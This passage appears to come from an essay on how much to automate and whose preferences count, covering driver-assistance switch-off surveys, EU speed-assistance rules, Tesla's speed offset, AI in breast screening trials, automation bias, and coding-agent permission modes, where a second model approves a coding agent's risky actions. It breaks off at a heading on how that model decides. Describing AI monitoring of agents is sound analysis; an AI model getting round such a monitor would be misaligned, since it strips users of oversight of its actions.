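German lorry drivers show much the same pattern as American car owners. In a survey reported by trans.info, about 56% did not regularly use lane keeping assistance, while 16% switched off speed assistance and 5% emergency braking. In the same survey, 53% found the frequent warnings, errors and interventions distracting or annoying, according to the European Transport Safety Council's *HGV safety systems frequently deactivated by drivers, according to German survey*. About a third of the drivers had received no instruction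 in using the systems, so some of the annoyance may come from not understanding the warnings.

British drivers switch off different systems for different reasons. The consumer group Which? surveyed 1,584 of them for *'Dangerous', 'annoying' and 'absolutely hopeless'*, and about half turned off at least one feature. GB News' *Drivers warn of 'terrifying' car features that make steering wheel 'suddenly spin'* adds that nearly half of drivers with speed assistance switched it off at least some of the time, mostly because they felt they didn't need it. Lane-keeping assistance was the second most likely to be switched off, at 42%, and half of those who disabled it told Which? that it was dangerous, annoying or distracting.

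These reasons deserve different responses. A driver who says the car tugged her towards a cyclist has evidence that the machine makes mistakes. But one who says he doesn't need help with his speed is predicting his own driving with little evidence, because most speeding trips end without a crash.

Switch-off rates vary too much between surveys to support a single figure. In Brake's *Choosing a new vehicle*, a UK survey by a road safety charity, 10.9% said they had switched off speed assistance. AFMA, an Australian fleet managers' association, reports that 60% of the country's drivers regularly switch off features they distrust or find frustrating. Counting everyone who sometimes disables a feature gives a higher figure than recording one setting on one day.

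Carmakers can't remove the annoyance of driver assistance without making a car less insurable. In CarExpert's *Australian drivers are turning off annoying safety systems study shows*, an engineer at Thatcham Research, which assesses vehicle risk for insurers, says a car that intervenes sooner is "inherently more insurable, but also more annoying to drive". Safety ratings that reward early intervention push designers towards more annoying systems.

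Rating bodies have begun to correct for this. ANCAP, the Australasian crash-test programme, shares most of its test protocols with its European counterpart, Euro NCAP. It has revised its criteria for 2026 to penalise cars with overzealous and annoying safety features, according to caradvice99's *Why 60% of Aussies hate this crucial car feature* (2026). This makes sense even for a body that cares only about crashes, since a system that performs well in tests cannot prevent crashes once the owner has disabled it.

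### A speed warning that returns at every start

Since 2024, the European Union has required all new cars sold there to include intelligent speed assistance (ISA), under a timetable set out in ETSC's *Intelligent Speed Assistance specifications officially published*. ISA reads speed limits from road signs, digital maps or both, and responds when the car exceeds them.

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) lets carmakers choose how the system responds. It may flash a symbol and then sound a warning, flash a symbol and then make the accelerator vibrate or push back, or push back through the accelerator alone. It may also limit the speed itself, usually by cutting engine power, and let the driver overrule it by pressing the accelerator harder. The warnings leave the driver to slow the car. Speed control is a higher level of automation because the car acts first and the driver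 has to overrule it to go faster.

Much of the regulation is meant to avoid irritating people. After the symbol flashes, the warning sound must be delayed by six seconds if the car is barely over the speed limit, but by only three if it is 30% over. The sound may last no more than five seconds, expressly to minimise annoyance. Carmakers may also add a button that silences a single warning.

ISA is adaptable automation that is on by default. The driver can switch it off, fully or in part, but it comes back on the next time she starts the car. Europalov's *Sikkerhetsfororordningen for motorvogner 2019*, a Norwegian guide to the legislation, argues that even slightly lower speeds prevent crashes or make them less severe, and that the driver should always keep full control of the speed. This arrangement serves both aims, because a driver can refuse help on any journey without disabling the system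 permanently.

How much is achieved by turning ISA back on at every start depends on how hard it is to switch off. Suppose a driver who dislikes ISA makes 1,000 trips a year. If the car remembered her setting, she would switch ISA off once and drive all 1,000 trips without it. If ISA comes back on at every start and she switches it off on 40% of trips, it still works on 600. If switching it off took a single press of a button by the steering wheel, she might do it every time out of habit. ETSC therefore wanted switching off to require a sequence of actions. The adopted rules require only that switching ISA back on takes no more steps than switching it off.

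Accuracy is a bigger weakness. In the approval test, the car must identify the correct speed limit for at least 90% of the distance driven, and for at least 80% on each type of road. A car that just passes may have the wrong limit for 2 km of a 20 km commute, or for one kilometre in five in town. The requirement covers only undamaged, visible signs in decent weather. A tester quoted by Autonomous Vehicle International argues that a system can pass approval and still work so poorly on real roads that drivers turn it off. The tester wants a standard that measures accuracy when it matters most.

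The research behind the rules could not show how many drivers would switch the feedback off. In a 2020 experiment by Carsten and colleagues, which ETSC summarises in a presentation, each participant drove without ISA and with five versions of it, to test how well each version curbed speeding and how well drivers accepted it. Participants could exceed the limit but could not switch the feedback off, so the experiment could only test how a beep affects people who have to live with it.

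The regulation does provide for better evidence. Manufacturers have to report how much driving takes place with ISA on and off, separately for the sound, the vibration, the pedal pressure and the speed control, and how often drivers override the limit. Starting in July 2024, approval authorities had to send the combined figures to the Commission at least every six months for two years. These figures are better evidence of dislike than of liking, because a driver who turns ISA off on every trip dislikes it, while one who leaves it on may only be keeping the default.

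### What drivers want an in-car agent to do by itself

ISA performs one function, but carmakers are also developing assistants that could operate many of a car's functions unprompted, and somebody has to choose a level of automation for each. Zepf, Stampf and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Informed Autonomy Design*, asked 126 drivers, nearly all living in Germany, which levels they would want for 14 functions, from adjusting the seat to overtaking, and let them select more than one level for each. The counts of their choices cover all the functions together.

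| Level | What happens | Selections |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The driver does it without support | 575 |
| 1 | The driver does it with suggestions from the system | 465 |
| 2 | The system does it after the driver approves | 534 |
| 3 | The system does it unless the driver vetoes | 258 |
| 4 | The system does it | 245 |

Selections fall by more than half between approval and veto, the first level at which the system goes ahead if the person says nothing. Levels 3 and 4 together account for only 24% of selections.

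The preferred level of automation varied widely between functions. Drivers wanted the most automation for weather updates (an average level of 2.77) and ambient lighting (2.48), much less for starting to drive (1.07), and the least for starting a film (0.53). Zepf and colleagues observe that drivers chose lower levels for functions that are unfamiliar or unusual in manual driving. They may be right, but the survey didn't measure how familiar drivers were with each function. People may also want to start a film themselves because they care which film it is, just as users of a feeding robot cared which marshmallow they got.

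The drivers also rated every function on twelve characteristics, such as whether it could endanger someone, embarrass the user or invade privacy. They tended to prefer lower levels for functions with more of these three risks, and higher levels for functions that could make the journey safer. The researchers then trained several models to predict the preferred levels from the ratings, so that a designer could enter a planned function's characteristics and get a recommendation.

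They tested this use by training each model on 13 functions and having it predict the levels drivers chose for the fourteenth. They scored predictions with F1, which combines the share of predicted levels that drivers had chosen with the share of chosen levels that the model predicted. The models scored between 39.1% and 39.7%. A model that predicts all five levels every time, which gives the designer no information, scores 37.5%.

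The models did better at ranking the 14 functions, with a correlation of 0.61 to 0.73 between the predicted and actual rankings. A designer could therefore use them to learn that drivers will probably accept more automation for the lighting than for phone calls, but not to learn what a particular driver wants. The predicted averages were also too close to the middle, ranging from 1.42 to 2.03 for one model, while the actual averages ranged from 0.51 to 2.81.

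An analysis of the answers shows why individual predictions fail. Differences between functions accounted for only 20% of the variation in preferred levels, and some people's preference for more automation in general accounted for another 20%. The remaining 60% was a mix of individual tastes for particular functions and noise. Even an ideal default for each function would leave many drivers wanting a different level, which is a good reason to make the level easy to change. However, these are stated preferences from people who had not used such an agent, and the survey didn't specify whether the imagined car was moving or parked.

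### Cars that drive like their owners

The owner of an automated car may also have views on how it drives. The obvious approach is to copy the owner's driving style, as air traffic researchers did with controllers' solutions. Basu and colleagues tested this approach in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car to Drive Like You?* (2017). People drove in a simulator and later rode in a simulated automated car that used several driving styles, including their own.

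Participants tended to prefer a more defensive driving style than their own. They liked the style they believed was theirs, but they actually drove more aggressively. A car that learned from its owner's driving would therefore get the preference wrong, while one that asked what style the owner wanted might come closer. This favours stated over revealed preference, because someone who is driving isn't choosing how she wants to be driven. A passenger can't anticipate the next manoeuvre as well as the driver can, so a gap in traffic that feels comfortable to someone at the wheel may alarm her as a passenger. Preferences also varied with the traffic situation, so one setting for all roads would fit poorly.

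The newer survey by Zepf and colleagues suggests that people also want a say in each decision. Average ratings for changing the driving mode (1.73) and overtaking (1.48) fell between a suggestion and a request for approval.

Tesla's supervised self-driving software steers, brakes and accelerates while a human watches the road. In the United States, drivers can set its driving style to Sloth, Chill, Standard, Hurry or Mad Max. According to Just Auto, these range from staying under the speed limit to exceeding it most aggressively. European drivers instead get a "speed offset", a margin above the limit that they set, and a function that adapts the maximum speed to the traffic.

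The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, provisionally approved the software on 10 April 2026. ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* criticises the decision. Other countries disagreed about the speed offset. According to TimesLIVE's *Sweden may oppose Tesla's supervised self-driving tech in Europe over speeding concerns* (2026), the Swedish Transport Administration wrote that letting automated systems routinely exceed speed limits could undermine both the law and the safety benefits of automation. It recommended a vote against EU-wide approval unless Tesla removed the function. Estonia accepted the software because the driver remains responsible, and Denmark's road authority also pointed to the driver's responsibility. InsideEVs reports that Tesla takes a similar view because the human can take over at any time.

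Responsibility for speeding determines who pays the fine, but it doesn't change how fast the car hits someone. Where the limit is 50 km/h, a car going 50% over it, at 75 km/h, has 2.25 times the kinetic energy it would have at the limit. At 10% over, or 55 km/h, it has 1.21 times the energy.

*Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that Tesla has since asked to reduce the largest permitted margin from 50% to 10%, and that RDW agreed. EU countries may vote on wider approval on 15 December, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026). Approval needs 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65% of the population. The offset still seems inconsistent with the ISA rules, which require a car on ordinary cruise control to slow down or sound a warning when it exceeds the limit.

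### When other people bear the risk

A man who keeps his feeding robot at a low level of automation spends his own time on it, but a driver who turns off a speed warning also increases the risk to pedestrians without their consent. IIHS's *ISA best practices* points out to fleet managers that speeding harms everyone who shares the road. If a preference should count because the person who holds it bears the consequences, drivers should choose their own seat position and lighting but not how far they may exceed the speed limit.

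Drivers' survey answers don't resolve this conflict. In the in-car agent survey, people wanted more control when a function was risky. But pedestrians need the safest result, whoever produces it, which is a reason to give drivers less control. There would be no conflict if drivers were reliably better than the machine at keeping to the speed limit, but they often speed on purpose.

The practical objection is that drivers switch off a system they dislike, and it then protects nobody. A system's benefit is roughly the reduction in crashes while it is on, multiplied by the share of driving with it on. Suppose, using invented figures, that an audible warning cuts crashes by 20% while it is on and a visual one by 6%. At the use rates Cox and colleagues found, 14% for audible warnings and 70% for visual ones, the audible warning would prevent 2.8% of crashes and the visual one 4.2%.

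Some evidence supports this objection. Lane departure warnings reduced crashes less in an IIHS study of US passenger vehicles than in earlier research. IIHS's *Lane departure warning, blind spot detection help drivers avoid trouble* suggests that this may be partly because drivers often turn the warnings off. The researcher, Jessica Cicchino, estimates that the results would have matched the earlier ones if drivers had kept the warnings on all the time.

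But the objection is about the design of the system and its default, and doesn't show that drivers who switch it off are right. In the invented example, the loud warning would prevent 6% of crashes if a better default raised its use from 14% to 30%. A higher threshold can also make a warning more acceptable without making it useless. In a US government study that Cox and colleagues cite, an alert at 8 mph over the limit significantly reduced the time people spent more than 8 mph over and more than 20 mph over.

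The warning threshold still has to suit the road's speed limit. With a 10 mph allowance, a driver on a 25 mph street gets no warning until 35 mph, and a pedestrian is far more likely to die when hit at 35 mph than at 25. Cox and colleagues propose a percentage instead. A margin of 11% would trigger the warning at about 28 mph on that street and about 78 mph on a 70 mph motorway.

Lawmakers could also remove the off switch, as carmakers have largely done with emergency braking. That works for emergency braking because it rarely intervenes. But a speed limiter acts all the time and may have the wrong limit for a tenth of the distance, so drivers need to be able to overrule it, as much for the safety of the people behind them as for their own comfort. This reason for an off switch gets weaker as the speed-limit readings become more accurate.

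The objection takes another form with Tesla's offset. A driver whose car refuses to speed can take the wheel and speed by hand, which would reduce safety if the software drives more safely than she does. That is disputed. According to InsideEVs, Greece's transport ministry complained that Tesla relied on data from across the Atlantic, but conceded that the software should greatly reduce accidents. Even if the software is safer, the argument supports the offset only if many drivers would stop using the software without it.

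Employers can make this decision for their drivers. *Intelligent speed assistance in fleet management* (Yahoodik, Epstein and colleagues, 2026) draws on the experience of 13 commercial fleets and six other organisations or experts with systems that actively limit a vehicle's speed. The fleets largely found that the systems reduced speeding, and some also saved money. These companies chose to adopt the technology, so their accounts may be more favourable than average, but they show that it can work even when the driver didn't ask for it.

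Private drivers' preferences also depend on what other cars have. Some drivers speed because they feel pressured by the car behind. In the survey that Cox and colleagues cite, most drivers agreed they would want an audible speed warning if 60% to 80% of cars had one. Asking people only about their own car therefore understates how many would accept a rule that applied to everybody.

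## Breast screening with human and machine readers

Unlike a driver, who hears her car's warnings, a woman who has a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) does not interact with the software that may help to read it. The screening programme chooses the level of automation, and she learns only whether she needs further tests. Because she has no setting to change, researchers have to ask her what she would prefer.

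Cancer is rare in screening mammograms. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports it in about 6 of every 1,000 women screened in the German programme. Radiologists look through hundreds of examinations a week and have to stay alert for the few that show cancer.

### Why two radiologists read each image

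European guidelines recommend double reading, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. In Germany, they read independently. If either sees something suspicious, both discuss the case with a head radiologist in a consensus conference, which decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. The second reader is there mainly to catch what the first missed, and the conference is there to remove false alarms. Without AI, about 111 of every 1,000 women screened had their images sent to a conference, 38 were recalled and fewer than 6 had cancer.

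A second reader adds more when the two readers make different mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each radiologist finds 75 of 100 cancers. If their misses are unrelated, the second finds about 19 of the 25 that the first missed, bringing the total to 94. But if both tend to overlook faint cancers in dense tissue, a second reader who is just as skilled and takes just as long might find only 5 of the 25, bringing the total to 80.

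Real programmes detect well under 94% of cancers. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026), the German programme detected about 70% between 2011 and 2016, despite double reading. Some of the rest were probably invisible at the time or grew quickly afterwards, so no reader could have found them. Programmes judge how much screening misses by using interval cancers, which are diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next appointment.

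Software could be a useful second reader if it finds some interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings after a clear result. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a test of Google's system on 115,973 past mammograms from British screening services. The system flagged 25% of the interval cancers. Human readers had cleared all of those women, so the system's mistakes differ from theirs.

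### Where the machine can go

A screening programme can use the same software at several levels of automation.

| Arrangement | What the machine does | Who else reads the image |
|---|---|---|
| Second reader | Reads independently and can send a case to the conference | One radiologist |
| Triage | Scores the image first, and the score decides how many people read it | One or two radiologists |
| Safety net | Alerts a radiologist who has just cleared an image it finds highly suspicious | Two radiologists |
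| Sole reader of low-risk images | Clears the images it finds least suspicious | Nobody for those images, two radiologists for the rest |

When a machine is used as second reader or safety net, the radiologist's first judgement stays independent because she makes it before she sees the machine's. Triage makes her judgement somewhat less independent if she can see the machine's score. Even if she can't, triage changes the proportion of cancers among the images she reads, and *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (2024) warns that this may subconsciously shift how readily she calls an image suspicious.

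The Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD tested software as the second reader on about 55,000 women. As Eisemann and colleagues summarise it, one radiologist and the software together found 4% more cancers than two radiologists and recalled 4% fewer women. The true increase in cancers found could be between zero and 9%, but the radiologist and software did at least as well as two radiologists with half the human reading.

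### Triage in the Swedish trial

The best evidence on any of these arrangements comes from MASAI, a trial in four towns in southwest Sweden. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report its main screening results in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, a computer randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or to reading with AI. The sixteen radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group's images to read.

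In the AI group, the software scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, which were 7.2% of the total. Radiologists saw the score from the start, but were supposed to read the image before switching on the software's marks for suspicious areas. They were instructed to recall women whose examinations scored in roughly the top 1%, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

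| | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

With AI, radiologists found 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%) and did 44% fewer readings, with almost no increase in false alarms. Higher automation therefore improved the joint performance of radiologists and AI.

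The trial tested the whole package, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the scores, the marks or the second reading of risky images. The researchers showed radiologists the scores to create a "beneficial bias", in which they would be slower to suspect cancer in a low-scoring image and slower to dismiss it in a high-scoring one. Most designers try to prevent a machine's output from influencing human judgement in this way.

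Radiologists still often disagreed with the software, recalling only 38.9% of the women in its highest-risk group despite the instruction. Recalling all 655 would have increased recalls in the whole AI group by about 400, or 36%. Hernström and colleagues take this as evidence that radiologists should keep the final decision. The figures show how many recalls the radiologists prevented, but whether they were right to dismiss those warnings depends on how many of the women later turned out to have cancer.

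Interval cancers give a better idea of what screening missed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 82 interval cancers in the AI group over two years and 93 in the other, a reduction of 12%. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41), although Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announces it as fewer missed cancers. The confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The trial aimed to show that the rate was at most 20% higher with AI, and it did so by a small margin.

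Gommers and colleagues also report that sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, rose from 73.8% (262 of 355 cancers) without AI to 80.5% (338 of 420) with it. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but only 11 fewer appeared over the next two years. Chance aside, the remaining 65 would have been found at a later screening or never caused any trouble. Finding a cancer early can save a woman's life, but finding a harmless one also raises sensitivity and leads to unnecessary treatment.

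The types of cancer found offer some reassurance. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, meaning they had begun to spread into surrounding tissue, and most of these were small. The other 23 were in situ cancers, which have not spread and may never do so, but the number of lowest-grade ones did not increase. It will take longer to find out how many of the 76 women benefited.

### German radiologists who chose case by case

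In the German study, PRAIM, radiologists decided for each examination whether to use the software. The study covered 461,818 women at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. It counted an examination as AI-supported if at least one of the two readers used the AI viewer, which happened in 260,739 examinations. The software, made by the Berlin company Vara, marked about 57% of all examinations as normal and about 1.5% as highly suspicious, and left the rest unmarked. Vara employees co-wrote the study.

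Eisemann and colleagues estimate that radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6% (confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled about the same share of women either way. But in situ cancers of the milk ducts made up about 0.6 of the one extra cancer per 1,000 women, so the concern about finding harmless cancers is greater here than in Sweden. The increase in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, was not statistically significant.

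These estimates depend on a large statistical correction. Radiologists could see the "normal" tag in their worklist before they chose a viewer. Some read all the normal-tagged examinations in the AI viewer, where they could go through them quickly, and then switched to their old software for the rest. The AI group therefore had more easy cases and fewer cancers. Without correction, its detection rate was only about 8% higher.

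The researchers had not expected this and had to change their analysis plan. They estimated how likely each examination was to be read with AI, given the pair of radiologists and the software's tag, and gave the most weight to examinations that were about as likely to be read with AI as without it. If a pair nearly always used the AI viewer for examinations with a given tag, those examinations got little weight because there were few others to compare them with. The method is sensible, and the result held under several alternatives. But it can't correct for unrecorded reasons for using the AI viewer, and because the correction more than doubled the effect, PRAIM is weaker evidence than a randomised trial of the same size.

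The choices are also weaker evidence of what radiologists wanted than they seem. Some radiologists switched viewers because the AI viewer at first lacked a zoom function that they used for difficult cases, or because their colleagues' notes didn't display properly across two programs. Someone reading the logs could therefore mistake a switch made to zoom in on a difficult image for distrust of the software.

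The safety net is easier to assess, since its alert appeared only after a radiologist had called an examination unsuspicious.

| What happened in the AI group | Examinations |
|---|---|
| The software found the images highly suspicious | 3,959 |
| A radiologist had cleared them and saw the alert | 2,233 |
| The radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 |
| The woman was recalled | 541 |
| She had cancer | 204 |

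Radiologists changed their decision in 48% of cases where they saw an alert, and about one alert in eleven led to a cancer diagnosis. These 204 cancers were 12% of the cancers found in the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed. That may be slightly too strong, because the other radiologist could have flagged some of them. Nobody yet knows how many cancers were among the 1,156 alerts that radiologists rejected.

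PRAIM also recorded the reverse check, in which radiologists read examinations that the AI had tagged "normal". In the AI group, they recalled 1,905 women after these readings, and 20 of them had cancer. That is 95 recalls for each cancer, compared with fewer than three for the safety net. Reading all 154,891 examinations tagged "normal" in this group once, at the average of 39 seconds that Eisemann and colleagues measured, takes nearly 1,700 hours.

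The researchers calculated what would have happened if radiologists had not read the images the software tagged as normal. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, recalls would have been 15% lower instead of 2.5% lower, and radiologists would have had 56.7% fewer examinations to read. On these figures, using the machine as sole reader of low-risk images performs best overall. However, the researchers calculated this after the fact and did not test it. The women also need to be followed for two or three more years, because the figures leave out cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed.

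### When readers follow a wrong suggestion

A human check on a machine is useful only if people notice when the machine is wrong. The best-known experiment on this in breast imaging is *Automation Bias in Mammography* by Dratsch and colleagues (2023). Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. In the main part of the experiment, 12 of the 40 suggestions were wrong.

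| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group gave the right rating less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. This is clearly automation bias, but the setting probably exaggerated it, because radiologists saw the suggestion while deciding and no patient depended on the result. A rating also counted as wrong if it was only one step off on the scale, which isn't the same as missing a cancer.

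Later work supports the difference between novices and experts. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for bulging arteries in brain scans. When the software wrongly marked something, inexperienced readers rated the scan "unremarkable" 23% of the time, compared with 63% without AI. Very experienced readers gave that rating 63% of the time either way. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026) asked trainee radiologists why they had revised their reading of a mammogram. When only their confidence changed, not their rating, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than themselves. This effect is hard to detect because the rating stays the same.

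Working radiologists in the two large studies rejected about half of the software's alerts in PRAIM and 61% of its strongest warnings in MASAI. They had good reason to expect false alarms, since most suspicious-looking images turn out to be harmless. But rejecting alarms doesn't protect a woman whose cancer the software has classified as normal.

PRAIM contains weak evidence that this could be a problem. Radiologists found 0.13 cancers per 1,000 normal-tagged examinations in the AI group and 0.23 per 1,000 in the control group, where neither radiologist used the AI viewer to submit the report. A tag that made radiologists less attentive would produce this pattern. But the figures rest on only 45 cancers, the two groups' images differed in other ways, and radiologists in the AI group recalled slightly more of these women. The median reading time for normal-tagged examinations was 16 seconds,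 about half that for untagged ones. Reading this quickly is sensible when the tag is right, but it gives radiologists little chance of noticing a wrong tag.

### Dividing the cases instead of sharing them

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that if people use a machine's advice badly, it may be better to have either the person or the machine handle each case alone, depending on which suits the case. In their experiment, professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays. Giving them the AI's predictions did not improve their performance on average, but giving them background information about the patient did.

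The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight and wrongly treated it as independent of what they had seen themselves. Suppose a radiologist thinks a patient has a 10% chance of a disease, then notices a shadow that makes the odds four times as high, raising the chance to about 31%. If the AI's prediction is based on the same shadow and she counts it as new evidence, she multiplies the odds by four again and arrives at 64%. Double reading has the same weakness when both radiologists rely on the same visible sign.

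Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless these errors can be corrected, cases should go either to a human or to the AI, and only rarely to a human with AI help. The August 2026 revision of their paper again finds no average benefit from showing radiologists the AI's predictions. In an interview with MIT IDE, a research centre on the digital economy, Moehring suggests another remedy, training the software to look for what radiologists don't already notice. Such a system might perform worse on its own but help radiologists more.

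Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) turn this idea into a rule for dividing cases in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*. Let *x* be the AI's estimate of the chance that a statement is true, and V(*x*) the share of such cases that people judge correctly when they see that estimate. Following the AI is right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. The rule is to automate whenever

max(*x*, 1 − *x*) > V(*x*)

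If the AI's confidence in a case is 95%, and people who are told this are right 90% of the time, the AI should decide without them. If its confidence is 60% and they are right 70% of the time, the case should go to them.

The researchers tested the rule with people who checked facts online. The best policy automated the cases in which the AI was confident and gave people the rest, along with the AI's estimate. Leaving out the estimate made almost no difference, so nearly all the benefit came from dividing the work. Showing people the estimate did help when they had to make every decision, as society might prefer. In the August 2026 version, the researchers also calculate that with a much stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the best policy would still give people some cases but would be only negligibly more accurate than full automation.

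Screening requires higher confidence than fact-checking. When 6 women in 1,000 have cancer, an image that is 95% certain to be healthy still carries about eight times the average risk. PRAIM's "normal" tag was far more selective, and radiologists found cancer in only about 0.17 of every 1,000 examinations tagged "normal". In screening, a missed cancer must also count as much worse than an unnecessary recall, but this version of the rule weights all errors equally.

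The meta-analysis *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) helps to explain how the chest X-ray experiment can be consistent with MASAI and PRAIM, where radiologists did better with AI. It pooled 106 experiments and found that people with AI usually did better than people alone, but on average worse than whichever of the two was better alone (an effect of −0.23 standard deviations). These losses were concentrated in tasks that involved decisions. Combinations tended to do better than the human alone when the human was the better of the two, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

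MASAI and PRAIM compared radiologists who had AI with radiologists who didn't, so neither shows that the combination beats the software alone. Counting cancers that appeared in the following years, Google's system caught 54.1% of cancers in the British test, while the first human reader caught 43.7%. The system also wrongly flagged slightly more healthy women. The pattern that Vaccaro and colleagues found suggests that adding a human to every case could make decisions worse here. But very few of their experiments divided the cases in advance, as triage does, so their average result is weak evidence about arrangements like MASAI's.

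Radiologists also act on information the software doesn't have. In MASAI's AI group, they recalled 169 women, 15% of all recalls, because of symptoms the women had reported. A programme that let software clear low-risk images would need another way to respond when a woman mentions a lump. It would also need people to monitor the software. When Google's system ran live at 12 British sites, the images differed enough from the older ones that the researchers had to recalibrate its threshold.

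### What women and radiologists want

Most women in surveys accept AI in screening but want a radiologist as well. Ozcan, Dogan and colleagues (2025) surveyed 518 patients in Texas for *Patient Perception of Artificial Intelligence Use in Interpretation of Screening Mammograms*. Only about 4% would accept a reading by AI alone, while 71% preferred AI as a second reader. *Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ongena, Yakar and colleagues, 2021) found similar views among Dutch women, with the most support for a radiologist as first reader and AI as second.

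British screening readers expressed much the same preferences in *AI in breast screening mammography* (de Vries, Colosimo and colleagues, 2022). They approved of AI replacing one of the two readers, objected to it replacing both, and were divided on triage. They answered before the first MASAI results came out, so their doubts about triage may since have faded. Högberg, Larsson and Lång (2023) surveyed Swedish breast radiologists, who largely supported AI in screening but were unsure about its risks and about who would be responsible for it. Lång also leads the MASAI trial.

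Under MASAI's triage, at least one radiologist read every woman's mammograms. For most women it was exactly one radiologist plus the software, which is close to what the patients in Texas preferred. Gommers says in a news release, quoted in the medical journal AJMC, that the results could justify using AI to ease radiologists' workload. The results don't justify removing the last human reader, because the trial did not test this.

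The conflict begins when only the machine reads low-risk images, an arrangement that PRAIM's calculation supports but women reject in surveys. Some of them may object only because they believe a radiologist is more accurate, and results could change their minds. A better survey question would be whether they would still want a human reader if it made no difference to accuracy.

Some would surely say yes, and accuracy figures would not prove them wrong. A woman may want to know that a person has looked at her images and answers for the result, even though she will probably never meet that person. Her preference has a stronger claim than that of the driver who turns off a speed warning and puts pedestrians at risk, because it mostly affects her own care. But meeting her preference takes up radiologists' scarce time, so other patients may wait longer.

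A woman's preference also affects how well screening works, because she can choose not to attend. If nobody had read the images that the AI tagged as normal in PRAIM's AI group, 20 of the group's 1,679 cancers (1.2%) would have gone undetected. If machine-only reading deterred 1.2% of women from attending, and those women were at average risk, the programme would miss about another 20 cancers.

A programme could let software clear low-risk images by default and have a radiologist read them for any woman who asks. In the MASAI trial, the invitation explained the study and women could opt out at their appointment, but only 172 of 106,106 did. This doesn't reliably show how many would ask for a human reader, since everyone in the trial had one anyway and many people keep whatever default they are given. But even if 5% of women asked, radiologists would still avoid 95% of the reading that the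 software could take over.

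## Coding agents and the move away from approval prompts

Makers of coding agents have moved faster towards automation than screening programmes, which hesitate to let software clear images that no radiologist has read. In August 2026 Anthropic changed the default in its coding agent, Claude Code, so that a second AI model, instead of the user, approves most of the risky steps. Its main argument for the change is that people approve nearly everything anyway, and it has published an unusual amount of data on the question.

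### What a permission setting controls

A coding agent is a language model connected to tools on a computer. A developer types a request, such as "fix this failing test", and the model responds with a tool call, an instruction to read a file, edit it or run a command. An ordinary program carries out the call and returns the result to the model, which chooses the next call. This continues until the model finishes or has a question. A long task can take hundreds of calls.

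The program in the middle can hold back any call. The permission mode determines which ones it does hold back and who can release them. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists six modes for Claude Code.

| Mode | What the agent may do without asking the user |
|---|---|
| Manual | Read files in the project folder |
| Accept edits | Also edit files and run common file commands |
| Plan | Read files, and run commands that a second model approves |
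| Auto | Everything, with a second model checking the riskier actions |
| Don't ask | Read files and use tools approved in advance (the program refuses everything else) |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything, with no check |

Manual mode is level 5 on the ten-step scale. In auto mode, an action goes ahead unless the second model blocks it, so the user's role shifts from approving actions towards observing them. Users can switch modes at any time with a keyboard shortcut, which makes Claude Code an example of adaptable automation.

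### How the default changed

When Anthropic introduced auto mode on 24 March 2026, Claude Code by default asked for approval before every file change and every shell command (a typed instruction to the computer). *Auto mode for Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) calls these default settings "purposefully conservative". Users who were tired of the prompts could turn them all off using an option with "dangerously" in its name. Auto mode was meant as a safer alternative to that option. It started as a preview for teams and became available to all users on 10 July.

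A month later, auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, starting on 14 August, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Some users who had chosen a different default were asked once whether they wanted to switch. Anthropic also stopped charging subscribers for the second model's work, which removed one reason to stay with Manual.

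On 22 October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week in most other Claude apps on the same three plans. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), checked against the software on 12 November, lists auto as the starting mode for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan. Sessions started by another program still begin in Manual.

Many developers don't choose their own default, because an employer can set it for everyone. Garner Health, one of Anthropic's customers, did this for all 550 of its employees.

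### How the second model decides

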